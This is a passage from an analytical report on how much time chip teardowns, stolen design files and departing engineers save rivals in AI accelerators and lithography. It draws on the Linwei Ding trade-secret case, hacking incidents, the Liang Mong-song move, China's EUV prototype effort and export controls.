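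That example shows the method's main weakness. Timings show how a chip behaves, but several different circuits could behave the same way. Measurements can also go wrong. Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran report the B200's FP4 speed as about 3,850 teraflops in one table and 7,700 in another.

A rival can replicate some parts of a chip by knowing only how they behave. Nvidia usually publishes only the maximum error of the unit that approximates functions such as sines and logarithms. In *SFU-Sim* (2026), researchers treated the unit as a black box and built a software model that reproduces its answers bit for bit. A competitor could use such a model to make its own chip give identical results, even with a different circuit.

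### What the law allows

US law generally allows a company to take apart a product that it obtained lawfully. The trade-secret chapter of the U.S. Code (2021) defines "improper means" to include theft, bribery and espionage, and expressly excludes reverse engineering. All state trade-secret laws also permit reverse engineering, according to *Reverse Engineering* (2017), part of an American Bar Association handbook.

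U.S. law has protected chip layouts separately since 1984. Under section 905 of the U.S. Code, only the owner may reproduce a protected layout "by optical, electronic, or any other means", or import and distribute chips that contain it. Taken alone, that could make it illegal to image a die, so the next section, U.S. Code's *Limitation on exclusive rights* (2021), lets anyone reproduce a layout to teach, analyse or evaluate it, and use the results in an original layout. Selling a straight copy is still an infringement.

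The legal right to reverse engineer a chip has limits. A thief cannot escape conviction by arguing that a teardown would have revealed the same secret. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual 1136 Defenses* cites a 1988 ruling that the test is whether the defendant used improper means. Courts disagree about contracts that forbid reverse engineering. According to Fish & Richardson's *IP Law Essentials*, a Texas court allowed a trade-secret claim against a defendant who gave a device to someone else for analysis despite a duty of confidentiality, while a California court held that private parties cannot add reverse engineering to the statutory list of improper means. Patents apply regardless of how a rival learned of an invention. Export controls also apply, so smuggling an accelerator to a laboratory is illegal even if analyzing it there would otherwise be legal.

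A resemblance between two chips is weak evidence of theft, because a rival could have found the shared feature lawfully by taking the chip apart. It is much stronger evidence if the rival has the original designer's internal signal names, engineers' comments or test programs, because a teardown would not reveal them.

### When a teardown saves time

The basic facts about a new accelerator rarely give one rival an edge over another, because makers announce many of them and specialist firms sell others. TechInsights, for example, offers some of its analyses only to subscribers, according to its *China's AI Chip Challenge* (2026). For a company that already designs accelerators, a teardown that reveals only such facts mostly confirms what it knew or could have bought.

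Taking a chip apart saves a rival time when the rival has a specific question, the answer is visible in the product, and the rival can act on it. Packaging probably offers the best examples. If engineers are choosing between several ways to connect memory to a processor, seeing which one the leader used, with what materials and spacing, can save them months of trials. A teardown can also help with design choices. A team that doubts whether a larger cache is worth the area can measure how much area the leader gave it. The leader has already gone through the failed attempts, and the rival learns that at least one approach works in volume production.

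A teardown helps least when manufacturing is the bottleneck, as it is for Huawei. Learning from a teardown is even harder with a lithography machine, because its performance depends on how engineers built and adjusted the parts.

Copying an entire chip, as Soviet engineers did with Western designs, also takes too long. The work cannot start until the product is on sale. Suppose the analysis takes six months, and redesigning the chip for another foundry, testing it and bringing it into production takes another two and a half years. The copy then ships three years after the original. If the leader's chips double in speed every year, its newest chip will by then be eight times faster than the copy. Epoch AI puts Huawei three to four years behind Nvidia, so on these assumptions copying whole chips would shorten the lag by a year at most.

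## What stolen design files are worth

Design files contain much of what a teardown doesn't reveal, including some of the reasoning behind the design. A thief may also get them before the product goes on sale. How much time the files save depends on which ones the thief took and what the recipient can do with them.

Stolen design files are more widely useful when they aren't tied to one foundry. A capable team can implement a specification for whatever process it has. Hardware code saves that team most of the writing, though engineers have to redo the timing and power work for a different foundry. Circuit lists and layouts are tied to the foundry they were made for, so a follower using a different one may get less help from a finished layout than from an earlier, less complete description of the chip.

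Assessing a theft requires knowing which files the thief took and which were missing, who received the stolen files, whether the recipient could build anything from them, whether a product followed, and how quickly the material went out of date. The case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, is unusually well documented, enough to answer each of these questions at least partly.

### What Ding copied

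Google hired Ding in 2019 to write software that helps GPUs run efficiently in its data centres. The job gave him access to confidential documents about the hardware as well as the software. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded such material to a personal cloud account from 21 May 2022 until 2 May 2023. He pasted the contents of Google's files into the Notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

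Prosecutors counted 1,255 documents with about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The trial was about 105 of them, which prosecutors said contained seven categories of trade secrets. The right-hand column below lists what else a recipient would have needed, an estimate based on how companies build such systems.

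| Category | What the documents covered | What a recipient would still need |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Instruction sets, protocols, internal specifications and implementation details for the four main parts of Google's TPU | Hardware code, layout, a foundry and HBM |
| 2 | Design, performance and operation of TPU chips, machines and systems | The same, plus companies to build the machines |
| 3 | Design of the software that manages TPUs and links them together | Working code and a similar chip |
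| 4 | Design, performance and operation of Google's GPU machines and systems | GPUs and a server maker |
| 5 | Design of the software that manages GPUs and links them together | Working code and GPUs |
| 6 | Specifications for a chip component in Google's network card | Hardware code, layout and a foundry |
| 7 | Design of the networking software for that card | Working code and the card |

The four main parts in category 1 are the processor that does most of the arithmetic, a second processor for data that is mostly zeros, the connection to memory, and the links to other TPUs. The seven categories cover much of what Google knows about turning chips into a supercomputer, including performance measurements that are not in marketing material.

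None of the seven descriptions mentions a circuit list, a layout or a complete set of hardware code. Reuters refers to "chip blueprints", and the "implementation level details" in category 1 might include pieces of code. But a layout has billions of shapes, so pasting text and diagrams into a notes app would not be a practical way to copy one. The quantity was also small by the standards of chip design. At 500 words a page, 14,000 pages come to about 7 million words, or perhaps 10 million tokens. Nvidia's archive of chip-design material, which Liu and colleagues used to train their model, had 23.1 billion tokens. Ding may have picked the most useful pages, but he had far less than a full archive.

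### Who could have used the files

In June 2022, less than a month after the uploads began, the head of Rongshu, a young Chinese company, offered Ding the job of chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan (about $14,800) a month. Rongshu planned to develop software that speeds up machine learning on GPUs. Ding was in China from late October 2022 to March 2023 and took part in meetings to raise money for the company, without telling Google about it.

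By the end of May 2023 Ding had founded Shanghai Zhisuan Technology and was its chief executive. Zhisuan proposed to build a cluster management system, the software that assigns work to thousands of accelerators. MiraclePlus, a start-up programme in Beijing, invested in exchange for 7 percent of the company. In November Ding sent a Zhisuan chat group a document that mentioned Google's platform of ten thousand accelerators and included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

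Zhisuan could not have made a TPU from these documents on its own, because it would have needed a large team of chip designers, a foundry and HBM. The GPU documents suited its business better. A company that could buy GPUs needed only programmers and servers to imitate how Google connects and manages them, and until October 2023 Nvidia could legally sell China chips modified to stay under the US limits. If the theft had led to a product, it would probably have been cluster software.

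No product based on the files Ding copied is known. His lawyer, Grant Fondo, told the jury that "he never used them, he never transferred them", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). Prosecutors did not have to prove use or transfer. They argued that the copying kept pace with Ding's business, and that he uploaded more documents when potential investors asked for technical details. If they are right, the material may have helped him sound credible and raise money, which is a real benefit but far less than a working accelerator.

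The government's expert witnesses testified that the documents would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for a supercomputer that Google had taken more than ten years to develop. That does not mean the documents would save a capable reader ten years. A follower in 2022 could already start from everything public, including Google's patents, which the defence said contained some of the supposed secrets, and would still have to build and debug the machine.

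Ding's lawyers also argued that Google had not protected the documents well enough for them to count as trade secrets. They said that more than 160,000 Google employees could open many of the 105 documents, but the indictment had described access as limited to employees whose work required it. The defence failed, as the jury found that Ding had stolen trade secrets in every category. The breadth of access still matters for judging how far the knowledge may have spread, because anyone who could open the documents could also have leaked them.

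Google noticed Ding in December 2023, when he uploaded more files while in China. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He did not mention his earlier uploads. On 29 December Google learned that he had presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing. It then searched his network history and found the earlier uploads. Its cameras showed that a colleague had been scanning Ding's badge at the office while Ding was away. The FBI searched Ding's home on 6 January 2024, a day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

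The seizure stopped Ding from taking his devices with him, but he could have transferred the files earlier. He had spent months in China while they were in a personal account.

### Two offences and a question of timing

Prosecutors charged Ding with the federal crimes of theft of trade secrets and economic espionage, with one count of each for every category of secrets. To prove theft, they had to show that he meant to benefit someone other than Google and knew or intended that Google would suffer. To prove espionage, they had to show that he knew or intended that the theft would benefit a foreign government, a body it controls, or one of its agents. The maximum sentence is 10 years for each count of theft and 15 for each count of espionage.

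A theft can be economic espionage even if no government ordered it. Before trial, Ding asked the court to dismiss the espionage charges because no foreign government had sponsored or coordinated the thefts. Judge Vince Chhabria refused, writing that the law contains no such requirement, Courthouse News reported. He also rejected an argument that Ding had to have disclosed the secrets. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* is too loose in attributing the later acquittal to a failure to prove that Ding worked for China, since prosecutors could have won without proving that.

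On 29 January 2026 the jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* described evidence that he wanted to help two entities controlled by the Chinese government develop an AI supercomputer and research custom chips. He had also applied to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, promising to help China reach an international level in computing infrastructure.

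Nearly all of this evidence came from the last four months of 2023. But the thefts prosecutors had built their case on ended in April, and Chhabria doubted that plans made in the autumn could show what Ding had intended in the spring. Prosecutors replied that Ding had also downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, when his interest in state customers was already clear. At a hearing in May 2026, covered in Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*, Chhabria said he could not see how moving files that Ding had already stolen was another theft. In June he added that prosecutors had not presented the download to the jury as a separate theft.

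The judge upheld the theft convictions later that month. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026), he wrote that there was "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he uploaded the files. On 20 August the judge acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. He found no sign at trial that Ding's colleagues in China had government ties, or that Ding intended to give secrets to anyone in the government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The judge wrote that the evidence suggested Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government" by late 2023.

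An acquittal like this means that no rational jury could have found the charge proved beyond reasonable doubt. It does not establish that the Chinese government gained nothing. Analysts can work with probabilities, so they can still use the evidence from late 2023, which suggests that state-controlled bodies would probably have been among Zhisuan's customers if it had succeeded.

### The sentence and the sanctions

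On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. Reports differ on the fine. Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) puts it at $2,500, and Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) at $25,000. The written judgment would show which figure is correct.

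These penalties are a poor measure of the files' technical value, because a judge sentencing a thief also considers the thief's conduct and the harm done, not just what the material might have been worth to a competent rival. In Ding's case, Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in the ruling, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

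In October the US State Department imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities. IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) lists them as the company that runs MiraclePlus, two of its investment funds, a firm owned by one of those funds, and Zhisuan. Rongshu is not among them. The sanctions freeze any property the entities have under US jurisdiction and prohibit nearly all transactions with them, according to OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026). Americans may not buy significant amounts of the entities' shares or debt.

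The government had used this law only once before, in February 2026, against a Russian businessman and two companies over secrets from another US firm (King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026)).

The sanctions do not show that anyone used Google's designs, and the State Department did not have to prove its claims to a jury. It said that Zhisuan had "knowingly engaged in, or benefitted from" a significant theft, and the founder's conduct would be enough to support that claim. It sanctioned MiraclePlus for providing support, and the other three for their ties to MiraclePlus.

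The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage charges, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

### How quickly a stolen design ages

Suppose the leader ships a product in year T and the follower, working alone, would ship its equal L years later. A thief delivers the design files in year t, and the follower needs b years to turn them into a product. The theft then saves

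S = (T + L) − (t + b)

years. Take a lag of four years, as between Huawei and Nvidia. The earlier example of copying a chip from a teardown assumed six months of analysis and two and a half years of redesign, testing and production. A complete set of files removes most of the analysis, so b is about 2.5. Files stolen on the day the product ships then save a year and a half. Files stolen two years before launch save three and a half years, and files stolen eighteen months after launch save nothing.

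The formula gives a low value for Ding's documents. Suppose they described the frontier of mid-2022. He was due to fly to Beijing in January 2024, and a capable chip company that started work that month would have had a product in mid-2026. A follower four years behind would have reached the 2022 frontier by then without help. In practice the work would have taken longer, because he had no layout and apparently little or no hardware code. At the pace of improvement that Nvidia's and Huawei's current chips imply, even a perfect copy would have been six or seven times slower than the leader's newest chip in mid-2026.

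The indictment's seven categories include no TPU generation numbers, so some of the documents may have described a chip that Google had not yet released. For a chip due in mid-2024, the same calculation instead gives a saving of two years. An assessor therefore needs the product's planned ship date as much as the date of the theft.

All this assumes that the follower can manufacture the design. If the follower's foundry causes the four-year lag, the files save no time, because the follower could have finished its own design while it waited for the foundry. Huawei is close to that position. The files could still save it engineering effort or help it get more performance out of the process it has.

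Parts of a design also lose value at different rates. A layout is worth little once the leader moves to a new process, and it may never have suited the follower's process. An idea that the follower is about to reach anyway also loses its value quickly. Huawei, for example, supported 4-bit arithmetic less than two years after Nvidia did. Methods for connecting and managing thousands of chips probably stay useful longer, since designers reuse them across generations and they do not depend on the foundry. Records of what the leader tried and rejected may stay useful longest, because they help with decisions about future chips.

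By this reasoning, Google's documents would have been worth more to Huawei than to Zhisuan, because Huawei has engineers who build large clusters and architects who could apply the documents to its next Ascend chip. Nothing in the case suggests that Huawei received them.

### Theft by intrusion

Hackers can copy far more data than an employee using a notes app, but the public usually learns less about what they took. This is because the victim has reason to play down the loss and the thief has reason to exaggerate it.

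In February 2022 an extortion group called Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia's network and claimed to have taken a terabyte of data. Among other things, the group wanted Nvidia to remove a limit on cryptocurrency mining from its gaming cards. Nvidia confirmed that the intruders had stolen employee credentials and some proprietary information and were leaking it online. The leak included source code for DLSS, software that sharpens the images in video games. None of this shows that the group had a complete accelerator design.

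Someone contacted AMD in December 2019 claiming to have test files for some of its current and future graphics products, and posted part of the material online. News reports described it as source code for graphics hardware and said the thief valued it at $100 million. AMD said in March 2020 that the stolen material was not core to the competitiveness or security of its graphics products. The files on future products could have been worth more than their quantity suggests, but a rival could not build a GPU from test files alone.

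Intrusions by a hacking group known as Chimera look more like industrial espionage. CyCraft, a Taiwanese security company, reported in 2020 that the group had attacked at least seven Taiwanese chip companies over about two years in search of source code, development software and chip designs. CyCraft linked the hackers to China. In 2023 the Dutch newspaper NRC reported that Chimera had also been inside the network of NXP, a Dutch chipmaker, from late 2017 until early 2020 and had stolen intellectual property, including chip designs. NXP said the breach had caused no material damage. NXP is best known for chips in cars and payment cards, so the case is weak evidence about accelerators.

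No public record traces the stolen files from any of these incidents to a competing chip. Chimera is the most worrying because its intruders stayed hidden for more than two years and did not advertise what they had. A company that loses unreleased designs this way may not know which of its next products a rival has already seen.

### What prosecutions can prove

A trial can establish facts that market figures and teardowns cannot, such as which documents an engineer copied and when. It can also correct an official account. After the verdict, a senior FBI official said in the Department of Justice announcement that Ding had stolen the secrets "on behalf of China's government". Seven months later, the judge found that the evidence could not support even the lesser claim that Ding knew or intended the government would benefit when he took them. Some warnings still cite a case after a court has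 narrowed it. The Korea Daily's *China AI Espionage* (November 2026) cited Ding's arrest as an example of a state campaign without mentioning the acquittal.

Chinese denials deserve the same scrutiny. China's commerce ministry said in October that the country's progress in AI had "nothing to do with" stolen trade secrets. A US court has convicted the founder of a Chinese AI company of stealing trade secrets, but it has not established that those secrets contributed to China's progress.

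Convictions prove that some thefts happened, but the number of prosecutions is a poor measure of how many. It equals the number of thefts multiplied by the share that someone detects and the share of those that prosecutors pursue. Suppose prosecutors pursued half of the thefts they knew about and brought ten cases. If companies detected half of all thefts, there were 40. If they detected one in a hundred, there were 2,000.

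Detected cases are also unlikely to be typical. Google logged file transfers, scanned for data leaving its network, and had an alarm for employees who seemed to be in two places at once. It still took 19 months from Ding's first upload to find the main theft, and only after he had uploaded more files from China and appeared at an investor conference. A thief who avoided those mistakes might have gone undetected. Ineptitude can expose a thief, but Adams and Brown (2026), in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage*, observe that it can also undermine proof of intent to benefit a foreign state.

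Prosecutors' priorities affect the sample too. The Justice and Commerce departments set up a joint strike force in 2023 to stop sensitive technology from reaching hostile states. At a hearing in April 2025, Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought Ding's case if it had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. If he was right, a count of prosecutions would overstate China's share of thefts, even if it undercounted the thefts that benefited China.

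The seriousness of a charge does not always show where stolen files went. In February 2026 US prosecutors charged three Silicon Valley engineers with stealing secrets about processor security and cryptography from Google and other companies. They alleged that some of the material went to Iran, but the charges were theft of trade secrets and obstruction, not the more serious offense of economic espionage. The processors were of the kind used in phones. Iran has no factory that could make an advanced one, but knowing how a processor protects secret data could help someone attack it.

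Official estimates of Chinese espionage mostly measure effort. The Korea Daily cites a European intelligence agency's estimate of about 600,000 Chinese intelligence and security personnel, including those in the police ministry. A force of that size makes it plausible that China steals more chip designs than courts hear about, but the figure does not show how many of those designs a Chinese company could use. Huawei's lag of several years could mean either that hackers and insiders have taken little of value or that they have taken a great deal that Chinese foundries cannot yet make.

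## What engineers carry when they change employer

An engineer who moves to a rival can help with problems that nobody at the old company wrote down. Suppose a new accelerator comes back from the foundry and crashes under heavy load. The fault could be in the power supply, signal timing, memory connection or firmware, for example. A team that checks twenty possible causes in random order, at one week each, needs ten and a half weeks on average to find the fault. An engineer who has seen similar crashes and can narrow the list to four needs two and a half. A written guide would help less, because the next crash will be different.

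Experienced engineers also know what failed. A finished layout doesn't show the designs that the team abandoned. Bug records preserve some of this history, but people tend to document their successes more carefully than their failures. Senior engineers can also run a team. They know whom to hire, how long checking the design will take, and when a chip is ready to go to the foundry. If the team sends it too early, they wait months for a corrected version.

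### Lawful moves, broken contracts and theft

Engineers may generally take their skills to a new job, even skills they learned at the old employer's expense. However, a confidentiality agreement can forbid them to disclose particular information, and a non-compete clause can forbid them to work for a rival for a set period. Breaking either can lead to a civil lawsuit, though California, where Nvidia and AMD have their headquarters, does not enforce non-competes against employees. Stealing trade secrets is a crime as well as grounds for a lawsuit, and passing on a secret recipe from memory can count as theft even if no file was copied.

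It is hard to prove that an engineer passed on a memorised secret, because remembering a recipe can look much like working it out again. Copied documents leave clearer evidence. TSMC's 2006 lawsuit against SMIC, which the companies settled, alleged that SMIC had copied stolen material "typographical error for typographical error", according to LexisNexis' *TSMC v. SMIC*. An engineer may remember a temperature or a gas mixture, but would not reproduce a colleague's typing mistakes from memory.

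### Founders from Nvidia and AMD

Former employees of Nvidia and AMD founded three of China's best-known accelerator companies. Their early products were well behind Nvidia's.

| Company | Founders' former employer | Early product | Nvidia product for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enflame (founded 2018) | AMD | DTU, 2019: 80 teraflops at 16 bits | V100, 2017: 125 teraflops |
| Moore Threads (2020) | Nvidia | S80 graphics card, 2022 | 1000 series, 2016: faster in tests |
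| MetaX (2020) | AMD | N100: 160 trillion 8-bit operations a second | A30, 2021: 330 trillion |

Enflame's founders, Zhao Lidong and Zhang Yalin, designed its first chip in the year they started the company and launched it a year later, according to AnandTech's *Hot Chips 2021 Live Blog* (2021). The chip had 14.1 billion transistors against 21.1 billion in Nvidia's V100, and it did almost as much arithmetic per transistor. That is respectable for a first attempt, though a chip built only for AI should do better than a GPU on this measure, because a GPU also needs circuits for graphics and scientific work. An American foundry made the chip, according to GlobalFoundries' *Enflame Technology Announces CloudBlazer with DTU Chip* (2019), so Enflame did not have to solve the manufacturing problem. The foundry used a process of the same 12 nm class that *New Chips for Machine Intelligence* (2019)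 lists for the V100.

Zhang Jianzhong, the founder of Moore Threads, spent 14 years at Nvidia and ran its China business, according to TrendForce's *China's GPU Trio Rise as NVIDIA Retreats*. He therefore brought knowledge of Nvidia's customers and how much they depend on CUDA. Moore Threads designed its MUSA software platform to let programmers reuse CUDA code. The company's hardware may owe less to Nvidia. Its S80 GPU appears to use an architecture from the British firm Imagination Technologies, according to T0@st's *Moore Threads MTT S80 GPU Benchmarked by PC Watch Japan*, although Moore Threads calls the design its own.

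The company's next products were closer to Nvidia's. In Dow's *Testing the elusive MTT S80*, the S80 trailed six-year-old graphics cards. The S4000 of 2023 beat Nvidia's server chips from 2018 but not those from 2020, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest Chinese competitor unveils cutting-edge new AI GPUs*. This implies a lag of three to five years. For the current chip, Moore Threads' *MTT S5000* claims more than 74 percent of the training performance of unnamed "leading international flagship products". A footnote gives 16-bit speeds of 989, 148 and 312 teraflops for three baseline chips, which match Nvidia's H100, H20 and A100. On paper, 74 percent of an H100 is about three times as fast as 74 percent of an A100. The company also says the S5000 processes long prompts 2.5 times as fast as a flagship, which is much easier to believe if the flagship was the H20, which Nvidia slowed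 down for the Chinese market. In December 2025 Moore Threads announced a successor that it placed between Nvidia's last two generations, but it gave no specifications or production date, according to Caixin Global's *Chinese GPU Maker Moore Threads Unveils AI Chip to Rival Nvidia* (2025).

MetaX's founder, Chen Weiliang, had worked at AMD in Shanghai since 2007. Both of his chief technology officers and several other managers also came from AMD, according to the Taipei Times (2025). MetaX's N100, an early chip for running models, was about half as fast as Nvidia's entry-level A30, according to figures in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese GPU Maker MetaX Emerges With Xisi N100, Gaming Card Coming Soon*. By 2024 nearly all of MetaX's revenue came from the C500, which the company says is comparable to Nvidia's A100 from 2020.

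Comparing MetaX with Cambricon, another Chinese chip company, helps show how much the AMD veterans contributed. Two brothers founded Cambricon in 2016. They were researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and had not built careers at an American chip company. TrendForce reports that Cambricon's Siyuan 590, launched in 2023, delivers about 80 percent of an A100's performance. Cambricon thus took seven years to come close to the A100, compared with about four for MetaX. Experience at AMD may explain part of the difference. But MetaX also started later, when there were more public designs to learn from and more investors looking for a Chinese Nvidia. The claim about the C500 also comes from MetaX itself.

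The veterans' companies do not dominate the Chinese market either. Cambricon had higher revenue than Moore Threads or MetaX in the first half of 2025. Peddie reports in *Enflame completes China's four-dragons IPOs* that Enflame had an estimated 1.7 percent of China's accelerator shipments that year. Huawei, the largest Chinese supplier, built its accelerators with an in-house team.

### Liang Mong-song at Samsung and SMIC

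Liang Mong-song made the best-known move between employers in chip manufacturing after TSMC passed him over for promotion. He had spent 17 years there and worked on its FinFET technology, in which part of each transistor stands up from the silicon like a fin to reduce current leakage. *The Liang Mong-song Story* (Chen, 2015) recounts that TSMC paid him an average of more than NT$36 million a year, over $1 million, but chose someone else as a research vice president in 2006 and gave him a project he considered second-rate. He left in 2009. Under his contract, he would forfeit shares if he joined a competitor within two years.

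Liang then became a visiting professor at a South Korean university backed by Samsung. He taught one course for three hours a week but spent 340 of 630 days in the country. TSMC's lawyers found that he was teaching at Samsung's own corporate university, inside its factory complex, and that his ten students were experienced Samsung employees. In July 2011, two months after receiving the last payment for his shares, he became chief technology officer of Samsung's System LSI division, which designed and made processors. Five former TSMC colleagues went with him. In December 2014, Samsung began mass production of FinFET chips, at least six months ahead of TSMC.

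TSMC suspected that Liang had given away its secrets, and had experts take apart four generations of chips. Samsung had got its technology from IBM, and its 65 nm chips looked like IBM's. But its 45, 32 and 28 nm chips looked more and more like TSMC's, with seven important features nearly identical. One was a diamond-shaped silicon-germanium structure, which was U-shaped in IBM's chips.

The resemblance has other possible explanations. Samsung could have seen the same shapes by taking TSMC's chips apart, as TSMC's experts did. A teardown would not have shown how to make them, though, and Liang and his colleagues could have saved Samsung many trials in working that out. But Liang is unlikely to explain the whole resemblance, because it began with the 45 nm generation, soon after he arrived in South Korea, and a foundry spends years developing a process before it sells any chips. Both companies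 also bought machines from the same few toolmakers, which favours similar solutions, and Samsung had a large research staff and budget.

A Taiwanese court at first refused to bar Liang from working for Samsung because his non-compete had expired. In May 2014 an appeal court barred him until the end of 2015, and the Supreme Court upheld the ban in August 2015. According to TIPLO's *TSCM Wins Case Against Former Exec for Leaking Trade Secrets to Samsung* (2015), no Taiwanese court had previously imposed such a ban after a non-compete ran out. The ban was a preventive measure in a civil case, not a conviction for theft, and it came too late to stop Samsung from overtaking TSMC.

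Lien and Shen reported in *Will Mong-song Liang face another trade secrets lawsuit?* (October 2017) that Liang had joined SMIC, which hoped he would help it make FinFET chips. SMIC started producing them at 14 nm in late 2019, and in 2023 Huawei sold a phone with a 7 nm-class processor from SMIC. TSMC had reached the equivalent generations in 2015 and 2018, about four and five years earlier.

Liang probably sped this up, but SMIC had other help. TSMC had already shown that a foundry could make 7 nm chips without EUV lithography. Techzine's *How close is China's EUV project to eliminating ASML's monopoly?* describes how SMIC did so by pushing older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines to their limit. SMIC could buy those machines abroad, and China imported about 180 of them between 2021 and 2024, according to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026).

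### Former ASML engineers and China's EUV prototype

China has no EUV machines from ASML, so a Chinese foundry that wants one needs someone in China to build it. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) described a prototype that a team of former ASML engineers had completed in early 2025 in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen. It filled most of a factory floor and produced EUV light, but it had not made any working chips. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

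In 2019, China began a drive to recruit chip experts working abroad, offering help with buying a home and signing bonuses starting at 3 million to 5 million yuan (roughly $420,000 to $700,000). The Shenzhen team included recently retired, Chinese-born ASML engineers, some of whom worked under false names. As part of its wider effort, China also recruited Lin Nan, once ASML's head of light source technology. Lin's group at a Shanghai institute filed eight EUV patents in 18 months.

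About 100 recent graduates take apart components of EUV and DUV machines and put them back together. A camera films each desk, and staff who successfully reassemble a component receive a bonus. The recordings let other people study skills that are hard to write down. The veterans presumably know which details matter, and Reuters' anonymous sources said that reverse-engineering the machines would have been nearly impossible without them. Outsiders have not examined the prototype, but the claim is plausible because a teardown reveals little about a lithography machine.

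The veterans could not bring ASML's suppliers with them. Low and colleagues count 5,100 such suppliers. The project has struggled to get optics as good as those from Carl Zeiss, the German company whose mirrors take months to make. After failing to match the size of ASML's machine, the team built a much larger one to get more power. The team also uses parts from old ASML machines and, according to two people, restricted components from Nikon and Canon.

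ASML built its first working EUV prototype in 2001, but chips made with its EUV machines did not go on sale until 2019. China's target of 2028 or 2030 is for working chips from a prototype, not commercial production, so ASML's timeline doesn't make it absurd. ASML shipped its first EUV tools in 2006 and then spent 13 years at a stage that Low and colleagues say could be called pre-commercial. They use the late 2030s as the starting point for forecasts of large-scale commercial use in China. If that means 2037 to 2039, China would need 12 to 14 years from its prototype, compared with ASML's 18. The four to six years saved would reflect the work of former ASML staff along with other help, such as state money, salvaged parts and the knowledge that EUV works.

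News from 2026 suggests modest progress. In August James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, reported that the prototype still had not produced chips, and that Chinese companies were making only five of the older DUV machines a year, while ASML made 130. In October a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed an EUV light source. The company said that 90 percent of the parts were Chinese and that mass production was three to five years away. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, reported an output of 15 watts. ASML's machines went into mass production with about 250 watts, and a weaker source takes longer to expose each wafer. Experts interviewed by Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, doubted that China would have a viable machine within a decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, suspected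 that such announcements were partly meant to convince the United States that its export controls were pointless.

### Legal limits on movement

In October 2022 the United States restricted what its citizens and permanent residents could do for China's advanced chip industry. Earlier rules of this kind covered only work related to weapons of mass destruction. The new rule applied even when no controlled American product was involved, according to K&L Gates' *US Government Imposes Significant New Export Controls* (2022), so advice alone could be illegal without a licence.

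Companies reacted quickly. Naura, a Chinese toolmaker, told its American employees to stop development work. The American toolmakers Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research withdrew their US staff from China, according to Evertiq. The memory maker YMTC asked its American employees to leave, though the US government later let some Americans continue working for Chinese chip companies, according to TechSpot's *The US is allowing some Americans to continue working*.

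These accounts report departures but do not measure how far the departures set any company back. Fortune (2022) estimated that the rule might affect hundreds of people. A Chinese white paper cited by RSIS (2022) projected a shortage of 250,000 chip specialists that year, and 500 people would be 0.2 percent of that. The rule could therefore have a large effect only if the people who left knew things that few others in China did. Some probably did, since they included founders and senior executives. But anyone determined to stay could give up US citizenship, and the rule does not cover a Chinese or Dutch citizen who leaves ASML in the Netherlands.

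Taiwanese law bars Chinese investment in chip design and requires approval for it in other parts of the chip industry, so Chinese companies have hired engineers through fronts. In 2021 investigators suspected Bitmain, a Chinese maker of cryptocurrency-mining chips, of illegally recruiting hundreds of engineers over three years (Taipei Times, 2021). Reuters' *Taiwan says China's SMIC suspected of illegally luring tech workers* reports that investigators alleged in 2025 that SMIC had set up a Taiwanese subsidiary that posed as a Samoan company, but it gives no estimate of how many people the subsidiary hired.

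Taiwan often investigates Chinese companies for recruiting its chip engineers, but there is little sign that this has stopped the recruiting. By April 2022 it had opened probes into about 100 Chinese companies but had prosecuted only seven since the start of 2021, according to the Taipei Times (2022). In August 2025 it was investigating 16 firms and had questioned 120 people, according to Reuters' *Taiwan Probes Chinese Firms for Poaching Chip Talent* (2025). Lee, reporting for Reuters, described searches at 49 locations in March 2026. The Next Web's *Taiwan is investigating 17 Chinese firms for poaching its chip talent* reported 64 searches and 114 people questioned that summer. The numbers may have stayed steady because companies are not deterred, or because investigators can carry out only so many raids.

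Contracts are hard to enforce once an engineer is in China. ASML's employees sign confidentiality agreements, but European privacy law limits how closely the company can track them after they leave. In 2019 ASML won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer it accused of stealing trade secrets. He filed for bankruptcy and, according to court documents cited by Reuters, still operates in Beijing with Chinese government support.

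### Testing the claim that talent matters most

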